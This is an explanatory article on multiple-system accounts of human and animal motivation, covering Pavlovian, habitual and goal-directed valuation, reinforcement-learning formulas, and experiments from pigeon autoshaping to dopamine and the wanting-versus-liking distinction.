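# Reflexes, emotions, habits and deliberate preferences: multiple-system accounts of human motivation

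## What it means to have several systems of motivation

Multiple-system accounts of motivation are theories in psychology and neuroscience according to which people and other animals have several partly separate systems for selecting actions, each with its own way of valuing things. The most developed of these theories grew out of experiments in which rats press levers for food. Researchers later adapted the experiments for people, and they took the theories' mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to choose.

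A dieter at a buffet jerks back from a dish that smells of bad fish, craves the chocolate cake, and reaches for the lasagne she has taken on every earlier visit, although she came in having resolved to eat salad. In everyday terms, she has a reflex, an emotion, a habit and a deliberate preference, and each prompts her to do something different.

Multiple-system theories claim that different processes, working from different information, produce the pulls she feels, and that one process could fail while the rest kept running. Feeling torn is not enough to establish this, because someone with a single ranking of options could hesitate just as long between two that were nearly tied. A *system* here is a hypothesised process that evaluates and selects actions by its own rule, and that an experimenter can disturb while the others stay intact. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*,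 described a growing consensus on three systems, which they called Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed. They noted that the exact number was still in dispute and that the three need not correspond to separate parts of the brain.

### Reward, value and two kinds of learning

The theories distinguish between "reward" and "value", which ordinary speech treats as near-synonyms. *Reward* is the immediate worth an event has for learning, not counting what follows it. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each state or event. The rule can depend on the condition of the body. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives the example of water, which is worth more to a thirsty animal. *Value* is the total reward that an agent can expect from a state or action onwards. Standing in the queue for a buffet brings almost no reward but has a high value because it leads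 to food.

Theorists usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.9, a meal worth 10 two steps ahead adds 8.1 to the value of the present moment.

Animals learn about rewards in more than one way. In *Pavlovian learning*, an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. The prediction then triggers an innate response. A cue that regularly comes before food makes the animal salivate, and a cue that comes before painful heat makes it draw away. In *instrumental learning*, the animal learns what to do from the results of its own actions. These actions can be arbitrary, such as pulling a chain. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, 2017) notes that Pavlovian learning can prepare an organism for the arrival of food but cannot help it get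 its next meal.

Habits and goal-directed actions are both instrumental, whereas Pavlovian responses look more like triggered movements than choices. This raises the question of why Pavlovian responses belong in a theory of value. Rangel and colleagues argue that because other systems can interrupt these responses, the responses must carry something like a value in order to compete. They infer this value from the competition, and the inference does not require that a person who flinches weighs options.

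### Storing a value and working one out

How might an animal come to have an estimate of what a lever press is worth? The simplest proposal is a running estimate, Q, which each new experience corrects:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old Q. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the reward the animal got minus the reward it expected. A positive error means the old estimate was too low, so Q goes up. If the error is negative, Q goes down. If the reward is just what the animal expected, Q stays the same, however good the reward was.

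Suppose food is worth 10 to a hungry rat, every press delivers it, Q starts at 0 and α is 0.2. The first press produces an error of 10 and raises Q to 2. The second produces an error of 8 and raises Q to 3.6, and the third raises it to 4.88. After thirty presses, Q is about 9.99 and the errors are almost zero.

When rewards lie several steps ahead, the learner cannot wait for all of them before correcting its estimate. The fuller version of the rule, which Rangel and colleagues set out for the habitual system, therefore replaces r with r + γQ′, where Q′ is the current estimate for the best action available at the next step. Each prediction helps to train the one before it, and value spreads backwards from the food to the events that lead up to it. Neuroscientists took this algebra seriously partly because of a 1997 finding by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, recounted by O'Doherty and colleagues,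 that short bursts of activity in neurons that release dopamine track a prediction error of this sort.

Such a rule produces a *cached value*, a stored estimate built from past experience that only new experience changes. This type of learning is *model-free* because the learner has no representation of what leads to what. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it as an elaborated form of Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that actions which led to reward in the past become more likely. O'Doherty and colleagues point out that a cached value doesn't record which reward the animal received or what state of need it was in at the time. In the example, the rat's value of 9.99 for the lever contains no information about food.

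*Model-based evaluation* computes the value of an action afresh, from a representation of its consequences and their present worth. (The model in question belongs to the animal, as a kind of map of its situation, and not to the scientist.) For a single step the calculation is

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, u(o) is what that outcome is worth now, and Σ tells us to add up over all the outcomes. For the hungry rat this gives 1 × 10, practically the same figure as the cached one. Now let the rat eat until it wants no more, so that u(food) drops to 0. The model-based value of pressing drops to 0 at once. The cached value is still 9.99, and it will stay there until the rat presses again and meets an outcome that it no longer likes.

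Model-based evaluation is often better where it is feasible. *Information processing in decision-making systems* (2012) adds that deliberation can handle options the agent has never tried, as long as the agent can imagine them. But evaluating a sequence of choices means searching a branching tree, and the computation grows quickly. Three options at each of five steps make 243 paths. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as trading computation for memory. Looking up a stored number takes little computation, but the agent needs a great deal of experience to make that number accurate.

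In 2005 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that model-free learning produces habits and model-based evaluation produces goal-directed actions. Much of the literature now uses the two pairs of terms interchangeably. This is convenient but a little risky, because "habit" and "goal-directed action" classify behaviour by whether it passes certain tests, while "model-free" and "model-based" describe algorithms. Experiments are needed to establish whether a given habit comes from a cached value.

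### Telling the systems apart

Dolan and Dayan give two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action has to reflect knowledge of how it relates to its outcome, and the animal has to want that outcome at the moment of choice. A *habit* is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's present worth. Watching a rat press a lever is not enough to tell whether the action is goal-directed or habitual.

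*Outcome devaluation* is the standard test of whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. In a design by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, which O'Doherty and colleagues describe, an animal learns two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain, that earn different foods. The experimenter then devalues one food by pairing it with illness or, in a common alternative, by feeding it to the animal until it refuses more. Afterwards, the animal gets access to the lever and chain again, but neither delivers food, and the experimenter counts responses. A goal-directed animal should cut back on the action that earned the devalued food, while an animal acting from habit should carry on as before.

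The absence of food in the final test, which psychologists call testing in extinction, helps distinguish the two kinds of animal. If the spoiled food still arrived, even a purely model-free learner would experience bad outcomes, register negative prediction errors and slow down, as a goal-directed animal would. The second action is a comparison, in case the animal is queasy or full and does less of everything. A companion test, contingency degradation, keeps the food as good as before but removes the causal link between pressing and food. Food becomes just as available without a press as with one, and a goal-directed animal presses less.

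In these tests, a selective drop in responding is fairly direct evidence that the animal used knowledge of the outcome. The lack of a drop is weaker evidence of a habit, because the devaluation may have failed, so a careful experimenter checks separately that the animal now rejects the food. Rats have shown both results, and the lack of a drop typically came after long training.

Both results could still come from one mechanism that works flexibly under some conditions and rigidly under others. To argue for two systems, researchers look for a *dissociation*, a finding that a manipulation changes one process and spares another. For example, damage to brain region A might ruin performance on one task but not on a second. Two systems would explain this, but so would a single system if the first task is harder. If both tasks use the same machinery and the first needs more of it, losing half the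 machinery could ruin performance on the first without affecting the second.

A *double dissociation* adds a manipulation with the reverse effect, such as damage to region B that ruins the second task and spares the first. Difficulty can no longer explain the results, since each task would have to be harder than the other. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the textbook case from language, in which damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. *Measuring unconscious cognition* gives the general argument that if one measure rises between two conditions while another falls, a single underlying source cannot drive both, at least if more of the source always means more on each measure.

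The corresponding evidence on motivation comes from the rat's medial prefrontal cortex. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to its prelimbic part ignore devaluation even after brief training, whereas rats with damage to its infralimbic part still respond to devaluation even after long training. Together these results are much stronger evidence for separate systems than either is alone, but they are not proof. A single mechanism that sets how flexible behaviour is could also explain them, if the first injury reduces flexibility and the second increases it. *Systemic neuropsychology* also cites older work in which double dissociations appeared in simulated networks that had no separable components in any strong sense.

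### Everyday words and the three systems

The dieter had four kinds of motivation, but Rangel and colleagues describe three systems, so the two lists cannot match one to one. The three rows of the table that have a counterpart match it only roughly.

| Everyday word | At the buffet | Nearest system | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Jerking back from the smell | Pavlovian | A pure reflex needs no learning and predicts nothing |
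| Emotion | Craving the cake | No single counterpart | Feelings affect several systems |
| Habit | Reaching for the lasagne | Habitual | Many everyday "habits" would stop if they no longer paid |
| Deliberate preference | Having resolved to eat salad | Goal-directed | Rats pass the tests without resolving anything |

For the first row, O'Doherty and colleagues reserve "reflex" for an unlearned reaction to a stimulus that is already present, such as pulling a hand off a hot surface. The spinal cord or brainstem often produces these reactions on its own. A Pavlovian response anticipates the stimulus. If the dieter recoils because a dish with that smell once made her ill, her response is Pavlovian, although she would surely call it a reflex.

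Emotion does not fit neatly into any one system of motivation. An older and still popular account has only two systems, a rational one that deliberates and an impulsive one that feels, and *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* notes how often writers identify the impulsive system with emotion. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* objects that the psychological and neural data point to at least three valuation systems. Gruber and McDonald (2012), in *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals*, reviewed experiments on rodents and proposed an emotional memory network that prompts approach or avoidance, much as a Pavlovian system would, and also invigorates or suppresses actions selected by other systems. On their model, the network does not itself select particular learned actions. *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation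 on decision-making in substance dependence* places emotional processing within planning too, because brain regions that deal with emotion help to determine how good a foreseen outcome seems, so a feeling could contribute to a deliberate choice as easily as it could obstruct one.

It can be hard to tell which system produces a craving for cake. Rangel and colleagues discuss a dieter who comes across a tasty dessert at a party. They suggest that if the situation is new to him, goal-directed evaluation may produce both the desire for the dessert and the resolve to refuse it, with one evaluation concerned with immediate taste and the other with long-term results. Inner conflict is therefore poor evidence that more than one kind of system is at work, or of which systems are involved.

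### The wider dual-process tradition

These theories belong to a larger family that divides the mind in two. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, distinguish three branches of it: research on executive control, which contrasts automatic with controlled action; research on reward-based learning, which contrasts habits with goal-directed behaviour; and research on judgment, which contrasts a quick, intuitive System 1 with a slower, reasoning System 2. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral names for two clusters of properties that other theorists had proposed. Daniel Kahneman later adopted them, according to Scientific American's *Kahneman's Clarity*, which credits Stanovich and his collaborator Richard West. Stanovich has since dropped the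 labels. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing because, they argue, "System 1" was always a set of systems. They define Type 2 by hypothetical thinking and its use of working memory, the small store that holds information in mind; speed, consciousness and the other properties typically go with the distinction but don't define it. Their distinction concerns how a process runs, and they defend it mainly for reasoning and decision making, whereas a theory of value learning has to specify where an action's worth comes from and what would change it. The dieter's recoil and her reach for the lasagne would both count as Type 1, although one is an innate kind of response and the other a product of repeated reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* nonetheless equates the fast system with model-free learning and the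 slow one with model-based, while *Dual-process theories and consciousness* treats the two distinctions as separate.

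## Reflexes and Pavlovian responses

A simple *reflex*, such as blinking at a puff of air, needs no learning. If a tone sounds just before every puff, the tone alone will eventually cause a blink. Psychologists call this a *conditioned reflex*, because an existing response has acquired a new trigger.

"Pavlovian response" is a wider term, because the innate response that a learned prediction triggers need not copy the response to the predicted event. A pigeon cannot eat a light, but if a light regularly comes before grain, the pigeon will walk up to the light and peck it. Cues for bad events produce a more varied set of responses. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, list withdrawal, freezing and, in extreme circumstances, fighting. (Whether the animal also feels fear is a separate question.)

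Approaching things that predict food is usually a good way to get it, so a Pavlovian response ordinarily looks just like a sensible choice. To tell the two apart, researchers need a situation in which the innate response leaves the animal worse off.

### Pecking that cancels the food

In 1968, P. L. Brown and H. M. Jenkins lit a pecking key shortly before delivering grain to pigeons. The pigeons got the grain whatever they did, but they began to peck the key. According to Dayan and colleagues, this procedure, known as *autoshaping*, produces reliable pecking sooner than rewarding the birds for each peck.

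A year later D. R. Williams and H. Williams changed the arrangement so that a peck at the lit key cancelled the grain for that trial, while a bird that left the key alone got fed. The pigeons pecked less than before, but they kept pecking and lost food as a result. Food never followed a peck, so the law of effect doesn't explain why the pecking persisted. But grain still followed the light on every trial without a peck, and each of those trials renewed the prediction of grain that prompted the next peck.

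This reasoning holds only if nothing else rewarded the pecks, but a change in the light may have been a reward in itself. In one version of the procedure, a peck also switched off the light. When pecks no longer did this immediately, three of the four pigeons tested stopped pecking. The size of the effect also varies. In another experiment, six of eight pigeons eventually pecked little or not at all once pecking cancelled the food.

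Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that selectively rewarding pecks changed how often the birds made long pecks but not how often they made short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that long pecks depend on their consequences. If they are right, a simple count of pecks mixes Pavlovian and instrumental behaviour, which might help explain why some birds seem to learn to stop pecking and others don't.

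### Animals that would not let go of the coin

Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, described similar failures outside the laboratory. They trained animals for exhibits, television and advertising, and had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. For one display, they taught a raccoon to drop coins into a metal box for food. It hesitated to let go of a single coin, and when given two it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food.

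Pigs learned a similar task quickly and performed it well for weeks or months. Then they began to drop the coins on the way to the bank, root at them and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day. The Brelands first suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the problem worse.

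They called the pattern "instinctive drift" because each animal had gradually shifted from the trained action towards its species' natural way of getting food. On a Pavlovian reading, training made the coin a strong predictor of food, and the animal came to treat the coin like food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) grouped instinctive drift with autoshaping as anomalies that required a new account of learning. They proposed that a situation first generates behaviour by principles separate from reinforcement, and that reinforcement then selectively eliminates some of that behaviour.

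These are trainers' reports without control groups, and one detail complicates the Pavlovian reading. Some chickens had learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide for food. About a fifth of them later began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor, almost always after the capsules had started to roll. A stationary capsule presumably also predicted food, so the prediction alone does not explain the pounding, and the look of the object seems to matter too.

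### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry young chicks in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a tracking device moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so a chick that walked 10 centimetres towards it ended up 10 centimetres further away. These chicks had to walk away from the cup to reach the food. For the 20 control chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they only had to walk further than usual. Half of each group saw only the cup move, and the other half saw their entire surroundings move with it.

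| What moved | Reached food, cup moving twice as far | Reached food, cup moving half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 35% of trials | 99% |
| Cup and surroundings | 22% | 94% |

Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days. When Hershberger then switched the device off, all four groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the poor performers were neither weak nor indifferent to food.

Dayan and colleagues cite the chicks as a case of Pavlovian approach overriding the behaviour that would be rewarded. Hershberger argued instead that an animal steers by making its target grow larger in its view, and that the apparatus reversed this feedback, so that each correction increased the error. On this account the chick's problem is steering, and a prediction of food plays no special part. One unusually successful chick fits either explanation. It kept its head up, sidestepped until a strip of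 glitter tape above the cup was straight in front of it, and only then looked down to eat. It failed on only six of its last 60 trials, but whenever it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others. The chick results are the least secure of the three sets of findings as evidence for a Pavlovian system.

### The same goals with fewer actions

Dayan and colleagues set out to include such failures in mathematical models of reinforcement learning. Standard models treated Pavlovian learning as learning to predict and instrumental learning as learning to act. But an animal's Pavlovian predictions can be observed only through its behavior, and the models did not include actions that predictions trigger directly.

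Their model of the pigeon has two actions, pecking and holding back, with learned values q(peck) and q(hold). It also has v, the average reward the bird has come to expect when the key lights up. Instrumental learning favours each action by the amount that its value exceeds v. Pavlovian learning adds a push of size v to pecking alone. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the share of control that the Pavlovian push gets:

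push to peck = (1 − ω)(q(peck) − v) + ωv

push to hold back = (1 − ω)(q(hold) − v)

The bird tends to take the action with the larger push, with some randomness. If it has learned the task perfectly, q(hold) is 1 and q(peck) is 0, so the push to hold back exceeds the push to peck by (1 − ω) − ωv. Because the bird gets food only when it holds back, v settles at the fraction of trials on which it does so. With ω at 2/3 and v at 1/2, the difference is 1/3 − 1/3, or zero, so the bird keeps pecking on half the trials and loses half its food. In the simulations, it held back on nearly every trial when ω was 0.2, but on only about 40% when ω was 0.8.

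The model also explains why the pecking neither takes over nor dies out. As the bird holds back more often, it gets more food, which raises v and strengthens the push to peck. If it pecks too often, v falls and the instrumental preference for holding back prevails again.

The Pavlovian and instrumental systems in this model respond to the same values but differ in the actions they can produce. Dayan and colleagues point out that animals will learn to press a lever just to switch on a light that used to come before food, so the light has value for instrumental learning too. Instrumental learning can attach almost any action to that value, whereas the Pavlovian repertoire consists largely of approach and withdrawal. The economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue instead explain lapses of self-control by a conflict between a deliberative system with long-term goals and an affective system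 that has only short-term ones. On the Pavlovian account, a person on the way to work turns into a bakery because the system can respond to a cream bun only by approaching it, and approach works on what is near. Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs illustrate the effect of distance. A dog released well back from a fence with food behind it ran round the fence, while a dog released close to the fence ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

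Willpower would then be, at least partly, a reduction in ω. Dayan and colleagues expect ω to start out high, since evolution has had a long time to make approach and withdrawal useful, and to change with experience of how well they work. Their model is a demonstration, and they chose several of its quantities for illustration. They also concede that it cannot explain all short-sighted choice, because people discount the future in a similarly inconsistent way in purely cognitive tasks with nothing to approach. A more testable suggestion is that Pavlovian responses interfere more with habits than with goal-directed actions, where the animal can foresee the bad result. This would explain why the Brelands' pigs worked well at first and deteriorated with practice.

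### Going and withholding in people

Studies of people use a simpler version of the idea:

weight(go) = Q(go) + πV(cue)

Q(go) is the learned value of acting, V(cue) is the reward or punishment that the cue predicts, and π sets the strength of the Pavlovian bias. The weight of withholding action is Q(no-go) alone. A predicted reward therefore increases the weight of acting, and a predicted punishment decreases it.

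Suppose a cue warns of a loss and acting is the better way to avoid it. Relative to withholding, let the instrumental values be Q(no-go) = 0 and Q(go) = 0.4, with V = −1 and π = 0.5. The weight of going is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is below 0, so the person tends to withhold even though acting is better. Under the usual rule for turning weights into probabilities, the bias lowers the chance of acting from about 60% to 48%. The bias can also make a person act when withholding is better. If a cue promises a win (V = 1) and withholding is better by 0.4, the weight of going is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, which is above 0, so the person tends to act.

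Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, tested for this bias in 47 healthy adults. On each trial the participant saw one of four abstract images and then a circle on one side of the screen. The participant could press a button to report the side or do nothing. Each image stood for one combination of correct action and possible outcome:

| | Possible win of £1 | Possible loss of £1 |
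|---|---|---|
| Pressing is correct | Go to win | Go to avoid losing |
| Not pressing is correct | No-go to win | No-go to avoid losing |

A correct choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. Participants knew that the feedback was unreliable and that either choice could be correct, but they had 60 trials per image to discover the rule by trial and error.

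In a task with four images and two choices, people learned about equally well from wins and from losses overall. But they were better at learning to press for a win than to avoid a loss, and better at learning to withhold to avoid a loss than for a win. This interaction was large (F(1,45) = 40.15, p < 0.001). Guitart-Masip and colleagues counted people as learners if they got at least 60% right overall, and 80% in the second half, for each image. Only 26 of the 47 did. A later study with money and electric shocks, *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance*, reports 81.1% accuracy for pressing to win and 65.1% for withholding to win.

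Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted six learning models to the choices. The model with the πV term fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It also included a constant bias towards pressing, because participants pressed more often than not from the start. A model in which people simply felt wins and losses with different intensity fitted worse. In the brain scans, no region showed an effect of winning versus losing on the value of actions that could explain the behaviour.

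Knowing the rule seems to remove part of the bias. In an earlier experiment, the same group told participants which action was correct for each image and trained them to high accuracy. The prospect of loss still interfered with pressing, but the prospect of a win did not interfere with withholding a press.

Researchers have since used the task in psychiatry. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, used eight cues and afterwards asked participants to choose between pairs of cues. Participants preferred cues for pressing to cues for withholding, and differences in what the cues had earned could not explain the preference. So while a cue's value can influence action, acting may also raise the cue's value, an effect the formula leaves out.

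### Cues that strengthen a separate action

In the go/no-go task, one image both predicts the outcome and marks the correct action, which makes the two kinds of learning hard to distinguish. An older design, *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, trains them in separate phases. In one phase, a tone comes before food, with no lever present. In another, the animal learns to press a lever for food, with no tone. In the test, the lever is back but, as in the devaluation tests, pressing it produces nothing. The experimenter turns the tone on and off and counts presses.

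The animal presses more vigorously while the tone is on. The tone did not signal that pressing would be rewarded, because the tone and pressing had never occurred together. In the formula, the tone adds a positive πV to an action that already has some Q. A cue for something bad can suppress pressing.

Transfer extends the idea of a Pavlovian response from specific movements to a general tendency to act more when things look good and less when they look bad. Pressing a lever or a button is arbitrary and learned, unlike the pigeon's peck, which has an obvious origin in feeding, so only the general tendency can be innate. The human experiments support such a bias, but they provide little evidence about whether people have any response as specific as the pigeon's peck.

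### Whether these responses express value at all

A sceptic could argue that Pavlovian responses are simply hardwired and involve no valuation. Rangel and colleagues inferred that these responses carry a value because they compete with other systems, but a sneeze can also interrupt a sentence, and nobody thinks sneezing involves valuing anything.

The usual reply is that Pavlovian responses depend on what the animal has learned to expect. Experimenters force-fed newly hatched chicks so that they never pecked at food or water. The chicks still made feeding movements at a lit key that came before food and drinking movements at one that came before water. They did not respond this way to a key that came before sand, and barely responded to one unrelated to food or water. The movements were evidently innate, but the chicks rarely made them unless they had learned to expect something they needed.

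*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) describes a sharper test, in which one key colour preceded food, another preceded a shock, and a peck would cancel either. The pigeons pecked at the food colour, losing the food, and failed to peck at the shock colour, receiving the shock. A fixed connection between lit keys and pecking can't produce that pattern. Such a connection can't explain the human results either, because Guitart-Masip and colleagues randomly assigned the images to the four conditions for each participant. Predictions can even change with bodily need before the animal experiences the outcome again, as an experiment with salt-deprived rats in the next section shows.

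The sneeze is therefore a poor comparison, but the evidence does not yet show that a bigger expected win produces a bigger push, as multiplying π by V implies. The go/no-go task used only £1 stakes, and none of the six models gave every win cue the same fixed push towards acting and every loss cue the same fixed push against it. Learning to classify each cue as simply good or bad might explain the choices about as well as learning a graded value. An experiment could distinguish the two by varying the stakes while keeping the correct action equally easy to learn.

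## Wanting and liking

Models of Pavlovian bias give each cue a single number for how good or bad its predicted outcome is. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since 1989 that an animal's attraction to a cue and its pleasure in the reward come from different processes in the brain. If they are right, the dieter at the buffet could crave a cake that she would hardly enjoy.

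*Wanting*, in Berridge's sense, is the motivational pull of a reward or its cue, whether or not the person consciously desires it. *Liking* is the pleasure reaction to a reward when it arrives. Berridge usually puts both words in quotation marks because their everyday meanings are wider. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes wanting from ordinary desire, which rests on an expectation that the thing will be good. The paper treats wanting as a Pavlovian process that works alongside cached habits and model-based expectations, so wanting adds detail to the three-system account but not a fourth system.

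### Measuring the pull and the pleasure

Experimenters measure wanting by approach and effort. They record how close a rat comes to a cue, whether it sniffs or nibbles the cue, and how much more it presses a lever while the cue is present. These measures don't show how much the rat enjoys the reward.

Researchers measure liking by watching the animal's face. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) compares the method to a parent judging whether a baby enjoys its dinner. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they like a taste, and gape and shake their heads when they dislike it. The experimenter squirts the liquid into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube and scores the reactions from slow-motion video. The rat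 doesn't have to fetch the liquid, so it can show liking even if it has no interest in finding food.

### Removing dopamine and adding it

In the 1980s the leading view was that dopamine produces pleasure. Berridge and Robinson held it too, until their own experiments went against it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they used a toxin to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and starve unless fed artificially.

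The rats' faces reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine. After the experimenters paired a sweet taste with illness, the rats began to react to the taste with disgust, as healthy rats do. Diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats, increased their positive reactions by the usual amount. Liking can evidently rise and fall even when these regions have almost no dopamine.

The rats may have stopped wanting food, but they may have lost something else. Dopamine also matters for movement, and other researchers think that it controls how much effort an animal makes or serves as a teaching signal. Raising dopamine gives a better test. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, rats with amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens pressed a lever for sugar more than usual while a sugar cue was on. The extra pressing began with the first cue and stopped when the cue ended, about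 30 seconds later. During a cue unrelated to sugar, the rats pressed no more than usual. A general boost to energy or effort would have raised pressing throughout. The extra dopamine did not increase the rats' pleasure reactions to sugar.

Rats can want something that hurts them. A rat normally avoids an electrified rod after one or two shocks. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments that used light to stimulate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered such a rod. These rats hovered over the rod, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to get back to it. *Wanting what hurts* (2025) attributes a special role in this effect to amygdala neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, and notes that no one with an addiction has ever received this kind of stimulation.

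*Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption* reports a result that doesn't fit so well. Salt-hungry mice ate less of the saltiest jelly on offer when the experimenters stimulated their dopamine neurons. The stimulation began five minutes before the jelly arrived, so it may not have made the jelly itself more attractive, but the result shows that more dopamine can accompany less eating.

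Liking seems to depend on smaller sites that respond to opioids. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge reported a "hedonic hotspot" in the nucleus accumbens where opioids increase the pleasure of sweetness. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, place it in the front half of a subregion called the medial shell. However, Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, report that opioid stimulation of the nucleus accumbens can also strengthen the pull of cues, so the hotspot isn't clear evidence that liking can rise without wanting. Diazepam did raise liking in rats that wouldn't eat, but their wanting may have been too damaged to rise with it. The evidence that dopamine changes wanting without changing liking is therefore clearer than the evidence that liking can change on its own.

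### Salt that turned from disgusting to attractive

Mike Robinson and Berridge tested whether a cue could become attractive when the animal had only had bad experiences with what the cue predicted. They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever came with a sound and predicted a squirt of salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the mouth. Another came with a different sound and predicted sugar solution, and the third predicted nothing. The rats' behavior did not affect what they got.

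After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in.

The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever slid out, the rats approached it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats tasted the strong salt in their new state only afterwards, and they now reacted to it mostly with pleasure. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

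In a separate group of rats, the salt cue and deficiency together raised a marker of neural activity in dopamine-related regions. Dayan and Berridge point out that deficiency alone had no detectable effect on that marker in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons begin. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, by another group, suggests that these neurons respond to salt according to need. Salt in the mouth pushed their activity below its resting level in normal rats, but in sodium-depleted rats it produced larger peaks than sugar did.

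### Why a cached value cannot do this

Suppose the strong salt is worth −1 to a normal rat. Training brings the lever's cached value, V, close to −1. The injections give the rat no new experience of the lever or salt, so V is still about −1 when the lever next appears, and a rat that relied on V would retreat. Each time the lever appeared without salt, the reward would be 0 instead of the predicted −1, and V would rise. With a learning rate of 0.2, V would reach about −0.11 after ten such presentations. More presentations would bring V closer to 0 but never above it, so at best the rat would become indifferent to the lever.

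Storing a separate cached value for each bodily state would not explain the result, because the rats had never been in this state before. General excitement would not explain why only their response to the salt lever changed. Robinson and Berridge concede that practice with the sugar lever may have made the rats more likely to find any lever attractive, but this doesn't explain why the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

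Frederick Toates had suggested in the 1980s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, that bodily state changes the pull of cues much as it changes the pleasure of rewards, as when food tastes better to a hungry person. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula:

pull of the cue = r̃(r, κ) + γV′

Here r is the learned reward attached to the cue, V′ is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ is the discount factor. The function r̃ adjusts r by a factor κ (kappa) that stands for the state of the body and brain. When the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1.

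For most appetites, Zhang and colleagues multiply a cue's value r by κ, so that its pull is r̃ = κr. A food cue worth 2 has a pull of 6 when κ is 3. Multiplication fails for the salt lever. With r at −1.3 and κ at 5, it gives −6.5, a stronger repulsion. When a value changes sign, they add the logarithm of κ instead, so that r̃ = r + log κ. With natural logarithms, the lever's pull becomes −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, and the rat approaches.

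Multiplying by a negative number would also make bad options good, but it would reverse their order. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the worst one the best. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what happens when an appetite changes.

Sodium deficiency has to raise κ for the salt lever alone, but a cached value of −1.3 doesn't record whether the bad outcome was salt or a shock. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. They argue that Pavlovian learning must have a model-based form, in which the lever calls up the taste of salt and the body's present need determines what that taste is worth. Remembering how the salt used to taste would not be enough, because all the rats' memories of it were unpleasant. The process doesn't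 require sophisticated foresight, since rats without a cortex can still revalue salt cues this way.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) makes a similar fix to a learning model by adding a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. This can explain why salt itself becomes rewarding. But a learner that stored only a value for the lever would still have to taste the salt again before the lever became attractive.

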